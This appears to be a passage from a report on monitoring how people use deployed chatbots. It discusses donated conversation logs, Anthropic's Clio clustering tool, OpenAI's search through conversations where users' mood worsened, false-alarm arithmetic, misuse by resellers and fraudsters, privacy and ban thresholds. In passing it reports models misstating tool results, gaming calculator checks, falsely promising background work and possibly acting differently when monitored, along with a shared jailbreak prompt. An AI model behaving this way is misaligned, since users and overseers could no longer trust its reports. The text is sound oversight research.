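Some existing collections of conversations are large enough to be useful. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection has 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about as many as OpenAI used for each of its three earlier models. The Sierra Leonean teachers asked 40,350 questions. If a misbehaviour never appeared in replays of those questions, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1 in 13,000 on its rate. The true limit would be higher, because only 469 teachers asked the questions and one person's questions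 tend to be alike.

The developer should replay an equal number of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the same model and compare the results. At GPT-5.4's overall rates, 40,000 replies would contain about 83 misstated tool results and 14 cases of calculator hacking. If the donated conversations produced 250 and 40 cases respectively, that would be strong evidence of a population gap. If the two sets produced similar numbers, developers could worry less about who is in their samples, at least for these kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison would not work for unsafe responses about self-harm, because 40,000 replies would contain only one or two, too few to show a difference.

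Donated conversations would have to keep the conditions in which people wrote them. The model should receive a question from a text-message service in its original 160 characters, without the earlier messages that the service hadn't kept. A WhatsApp question should include the instructions that the charity's software added. People who know the language should check a sample of the grades, because a grading program that misreads Kinyarwanda could report a false difference between the groups or miss a real one.

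Consent is more complicated for these users than for most ChatGPT users. A phone's owner can't give permission for a neighbour who borrowed it, and removing names may not hide the identity of a village's only teacher. People who let a university or charity study their questions have not necessarily agreed to let an AI company use those questions, so the company would have to ask them for permission.

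## What to look for after release

Replays and donated conversations both rely on what people asked an earlier model. After release, a developer can study what people ask the new one, though not by reading every message. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clio* that people send chatbots millions of messages a day, that many contain private or business information, and that some would distress the staff who read them.

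A developer can instead look for patterns worth investigating. Six are especially relevant to unplanned uses, though all can have innocent causes.

| Signal | What it would look like | Possible innocent cause | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New topic | Conversations that match nothing on the developer's list of expected uses | The list was too narrow | Count them, then test the model on similar requests |
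| Fast growth | One country, language or price tier doubles its share within weeks | School exams, a price cut or a phone company's new bundle | Check whether the topics changed too, and ask someone local |
| One account, many people | Unrelated questions at all hours, perhaps in several languages | A family phone, a school or a charity's chatbot | Compare the volume with what a household could type, then ask the account holder |
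| Spreading trick | Strangers start using the same unusual format | A popular video, a teacher's handout or an app's built-in instructions | Find the source and test what the trick gets the model to do |
| Unexpected success | Users finish tasks that the model failed in tests | Easier tasks, or users who don't notice mistakes | Try the users' method on the original test |
| Giving up or distress | People rephrase, complain or leave | Bad news, a poor connection or a second person on the phone | Check the replies for mistakes, and ask people why they left |

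### Grouping conversations without reading them

Clio is Anthropic's system for finding out what people use its Claude models for. It works in six steps.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers and puts similar answers in the same group.
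3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that reveals private information. This includes details that could identify a small organisation or a village of 100 people.
6. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can search.

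If several hundred people asked Claude to find mistakes in knitting charts, the analysts would see a group title such as "Check knitting patterns for errors" and the group's size, but none of the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They also ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a large company can afford.

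In a million real conversations, Clio found groups of people who wanted help interpreting dreams, running fantasy role-playing games and modelling road traffic. Anthropic also used Clio in October 2024, when the company released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic had red-teamed this ability but didn't expect to have foreseen every problem, so its safety staff studied groups of conversations in which Claude used a computer. They adjusted their safeguards and acted against some accounts.

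Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each use it to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations, though they saw only grouped results. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks (work that affects others or is hard to undo). Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such tasks themselves.

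The pilot also revealed weaknesses in the method. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. Claude can also exaggerate in its labels, for example by describing help with a legal question as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withheld one set of the Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups.

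Researchers who can't read the conversations are unlikely to catch such errors. Anthropic had them first try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat failed on conversations with Claude, whose users write about different things, so a tool for finding the population gap can also be affected by one.

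### Measuring new topics and growth

A developer can recognise a new topic only if, before release, it wrote down the uses it expected. GiveDirectly's list for its chatbot in Rwanda would have had three entries, and a question about a coughing child would have stood out. Broad headings make unexpected topics harder to see, as they did in the four-country study of ChatGPT use.

Growth in a topic is hard to measure because counts also vary by chance. If a developer expects a weekly sample to contain 400 conversations on some topic, chance alone will typically move the count by about 20, the square root of 400. A count of 430 is therefore only weak evidence of growth, while a count of 600 is worth investigating. But a developer that tracks 3,000 topics will see about three increases a week, by chance alone, that are large enough to have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any one topic.

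Two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different groups, so Anthropic recommends using the groups to discover what people do and fixed categories to measure how often they do it.

Clio compares use across languages, but the version Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 does not support analysis by geography. This limit helps protect privacy. To notice growth in one country, a developer would need other records, such as where people pay from. The developer should also find out why use is growing before restricting anyone, or it may shut out innocent people, as Wikipedia's volunteers did in Angola.

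### Accounts and tricks that many people share

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and can trace a group back to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can see these results.

Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio, which groups conversations by meaning, uncovered many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were producing spam. In another group, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Grouping by meaning caught some attempts that a search for identical wording would have missed.

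The same search would also pick up harmless discoveries. If Clio had existed in July 2020, it might have found a small but growing group of GPT-3 conversations in which fictional characters did arithmetic. Researchers could then have given the model a standard arithmetic test, with and without a character.

Clio also found accounts that resold access to Claude, which is still a problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour having Claude draft a grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses. Anyone who assumed that one person was using the account would have found its behaviour very hard to interpret.

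Message volume helps to distinguish resellers from families. A household that shares a phone might send a hundred messages on a busy day, but not ten thousand. A charity's volume may be as high as a reseller's, though, because one account may legitimately serve hundreds of teachers, so the developer would have to ask the account holders who they are.

Anthropic's report also describes a fraud that could not be seen in any single conversation. A company in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 characters powered by Claude talking to at least 25,000 people. They sent about 2.4 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and the exchanges showed neither the deception nor the charges. The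 company also hired real people for video calls to convince customers that the other profiles were real.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar mixture of people and software in a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. A chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist, and workers then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the men for money. Some users weren't very secretive, and one gave their occupation as "scammer" in a request for tax advice.

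These reports show that large-scale misuse leaves patterns across accounts, but they are weak evidence of how well monitoring works. Anthropic also gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources, so its own software may not have found every case it reports. The companies choose striking examples, and nobody can count the operations they missed. OpenAI estimated that the romance scam was taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it based that estimate mainly on the scammers' own messages, which it couldn't verify.

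### When users succeed at what testers could not

Testers may find that a model solves 20% of a set of programming problems, while users seem to get working solutions to similar problems most of the time. The users may have found a better method, which would be an elicitation gap. Or their problems may be easier, or they may be doing much of the work themselves, as Robertson did when coaching GPT-3 through sums.

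The records alone can't settle this, because a satisfied user may have accepted a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable correct answers as an obstacle to monitoring any deployed system. The developer can instead try the users' method on a test with known correct answers. If the score rises from, say, 20% to 60%, the developer should repeat its tests for dangerous abilities with the new method, because the original scores on those tests may be too low for the same reason.

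Another model can help search for such cases if somebody checks its judgement. For a study of how much time Claude saves programmers, METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study and found a correlation. Similarly, a developer could take a few hundred cases in which users had confirmed the result, have a model guess whether each user succeeded, and compare its guesses with the confirmed results.

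### OpenAI's search through worsening moods

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has searched for unknown problems by looking for users who became unhappy. Reasoning models read old ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings allow it and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. When they find such signs, they judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. They then group the problems by theme.

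In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and insisted that there had been no recent one in the user's area. In another, it repeatedly promised to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. A third user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the user discovered only after running the program that it deleted whole rows.

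A tester who read the spreadsheet program might well have thought it was fine. The problem became clear from the user's next message, which a replay that stops after one reply would leave out.

Sheahan checked the method in two ways. The judging models saw only conversations and identified known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less casual tone. Sheahan also gave them a mixture of harmless and problematic conversations that human experts had rated for severity. GPT-5 detected problems more accurately than the older models o3 and o1, and its severity ratings were closer to the experts'.

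Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. These conversations are a good place to start looking for violations, but a worsening mood is only modest evidence that any one of them contains a violation. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of those where the user's mood worsened would, and in the remaining 98% the mood would have worsened for some other reason.

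The method depends on people showing that they are unhappy. A father saving his daughter's leftover antibiotics for her brother may be pleased when a chatbot approves. Someone who gets a useless reply may just close the app. Most of the teachers in Sierra Leone had stopped using their chatbot by the end of the study, and their last messages may not show why.

A user who stops asking a model for help after a refusal may carry on elsewhere. OpenAI's models refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

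### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if the misuse it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 in every million conversations involve a certain kind of misuse. A program catches 90% of them, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it catches 9 of the 10 and flags about 1,000 of the other 999,990. The chance that a flagged conversation is really misuse is

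9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 84 hours to find nine real cases. Catching all ten would raise the chance that an alarm is real to only 1%, so the developer needs to reduce the false alarms.

One way to raise the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse is to run a second program on them. Suppose it also catches 90% of real misuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's. It would keep an average of 8.1 of the 9 real cases and 10 of the 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a remaining case is real would rise to 45%.

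The two programs are likely to share some mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs meant to detect harmful conversations, often flagged requests for help with CVs, questions about network programming and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. A second program built from similar examples might make the same errors.

Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can learn by counting each account's flags. An account with 100 fraudulent conversations would get about 90 flags. If false alarms were random, an innocent account with 100 conversations would have less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting three or more. But similar conversations can trigger the same false alarm, so a keen Dungeons & Dragons player could get three in an evening.

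False alarms may also be more common for some groups. Translated messages, or questions squeezed into 160 characters, could easily confuse a program that learned from fluent English. Suppose people who write this way account for 1% of conversations, and the program wrongly flags 1% of their conversations but only 0.1% of everyone else's. Their conversations would then produce about 9% of the false alarms. A developer should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each language and type of service before acting on the flags.

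### What the logs leave out

All these methods need records of what people asked, and many uses leave none that the developer can read.

Developers can lose sight of how their models are used, most clearly when people download a model and run it on their own computers. A developer can also lose sight of a system that its model helped to build. Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to develop a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards, and the finished version ran on a local model, so the ban ended Claude's help with the software but did not stop the surveillance.

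Resellers hide who is sending requests to a model. They may also endanger their customers, because they often save conversations and sell them without the customers' knowledge, according to Anthropic. Someone who buys cheap access this way, perhaps because no official service operates in their country, gets less privacy than a regular subscriber.

A text-message service such as Africell's AfriGPT sits between the model's developer and its users. The phone company knows which number sent each question, but the developer may see only a stream of short, unconnected messages from one business customer, and so be unable to notice a user's mood worsening from one message to the next.

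Business use is often missing as well. Anthropic left business accounts and the API out of its pilot with outside researchers. Its safety investigations cover some API traffic, but exclude certain trusted organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. Such an agreement helps a clinic or charity protect its patients' privacy, but it also means Anthropic can't notice if the organisation's chatbot starts giving bad advice.

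Some operations use several models, each of which handles only part of the work. The dating apps used other companies' AI for pictures and suggested replies. Other operations rely heavily on people. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control. Much of what it published was apparently original work by local employees who didn't know who they were working for.

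Field studies can fill some of these gaps. A developer could work with a local organisation that people already trust, such as a clinic, a farmers' group or the charity that runs the chatbot. The study might go like this:

1. Find people who use the service, including those who borrow a phone and those who have stopped.
2. Ask everyone who uses a shared phone for permission, not just its owner.
3. Ask what they used the chatbot for last, and compare their answers with the records where records exist.
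4. Return a few weeks later and ask what they did with the answer and what happened.
5. Send the developer a summary of the patterns, without names or conversations.

The fourth step provides information that logs don't contain about what happened to users afterwards. A log can show that a chatbot told a farmer how much fertiliser to use, but only the farmer knows whether the crop survived. M-PESA's team sent researchers to its customers for the same reason.

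Field studies are slow, and people may not admit to fraud or to asking embarrassing questions. One of Rao and colleagues' participants complained that approval can take months even for research that is exempt from full ethical review. Surveys inside an app are quicker, but another participant expected most people to ignore them and only the unhappy ones to reply. A local partner, such as a charity, may hesitate to report that the chatbot is doing harm if it depends on the developer for free access.

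### Official categories and reporting duties

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories and describe problems with each. They drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants.

| Category | Question | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Gradual decline is hard to detect, and correct answers for comparison are scarce |
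| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Developers know little about who the users are, what they intend and how use changes them |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Laws are complicated, and few organisations track violations of their terms of service |
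| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Measures of benefit are lacking, and the effects of downloaded models are hard to trace |

Most of the six signals for unplanned uses fall under human factors. This category came up more often among workshop participants than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it.

Some problems affect every category. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, so their counts are hard to combine. Participants were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to publish incidents that make them look bad.

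The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives developers two days to file a first report if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The act has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

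These reporting duties begin only after someone has connected a serious harm to the model. A new use for knitters would never qualify, because it causes no serious harm. If a chatbot's rounding led a nurse to give a child the wrong dose, the harm would be serious, but the clinic might blame the nurse and the developer might never hear of it. Reporting rules therefore work best for failures that are already visible, and a developer that wants earlier warning has to look for weaker signals itself.

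### Privacy and people with no alternative

Closer monitoring is most justified when no single conversation reveals the harm. The 25,000 people who talked to the dating apps' characters had little chance of discovering the fraud themselves, and each day of delay added about 170,000 messages. Testing before release would not have helped much, since Claude was doing what companion apps normally use it to do.

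Monitoring AI use after release intrudes on users' privacy, and people with few resources may be affected more. They ask chatbots about illness and family quarrels, sometimes on a borrowed phone, and may have no other service to switch to if they dislike the terms. A summary without names can still expose a community, for example by revealing that many speakers of a minority language ask about a stigmatised disease.

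Anthropic replies that analysts can learn a great deal from groups without seeing individuals. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify anyone from its pilot data, and they could not. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented patient conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out their kind of attack, while Anthropic considers the attack impractical against the real system. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size, which should make people harder to identify but would also hide small groups of unusual users.

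The privacy protections are also weakest in searches for misuse, where users have the most at stake, because the developer can't act on misuse without tracing it to an account. A reasonable compromise is to start with anonymous groups of conversations and let a few staff open individual ones only when a group gives them good reason. Anthropic describes its safety work in roughly these terms, and says it does not automatically ban people based on Clio's groups alone.

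How sure should a developer be before it cuts someone off? Let *p* be the chance that the account is really misusing the model, *H* the harm that a ban would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm of banning an innocent user. A ban does more good than harm if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

Suppose *H* is 9 and *C* is 1, because an innocent user could easily switch to another chatbot. The developer should then be at least 10% sure before banning a user. The single detector in the earlier example gave 0.9%, which is too low, but the two detectors together gave 45%, which is enough. For someone whose phone works with only one chatbot, a ban might do ten times as much harm. With *C* at 10, the developer should be at least 53% sure, so 45% would no longer justify a ban.

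If the account belongs to a charity, *C* includes the harm to everybody who depends on it. A ban meant for one abusive teacher in Sierra Leone could have cut off hundreds of others.

Criminals could pose as charities or poor users if these received gentler treatment, but a developer has options besides a ban. It can slow an account down, block only the suspicious kind of request, or ask the organisation that runs the service to deal with one user. It can also make mistakes easier to correct. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little public information about whether developers offer any appeal. Someone who can only send text messages couldn't use an appeal form on a website, so the developer would have to accept appeals by text, in the languages its users write.
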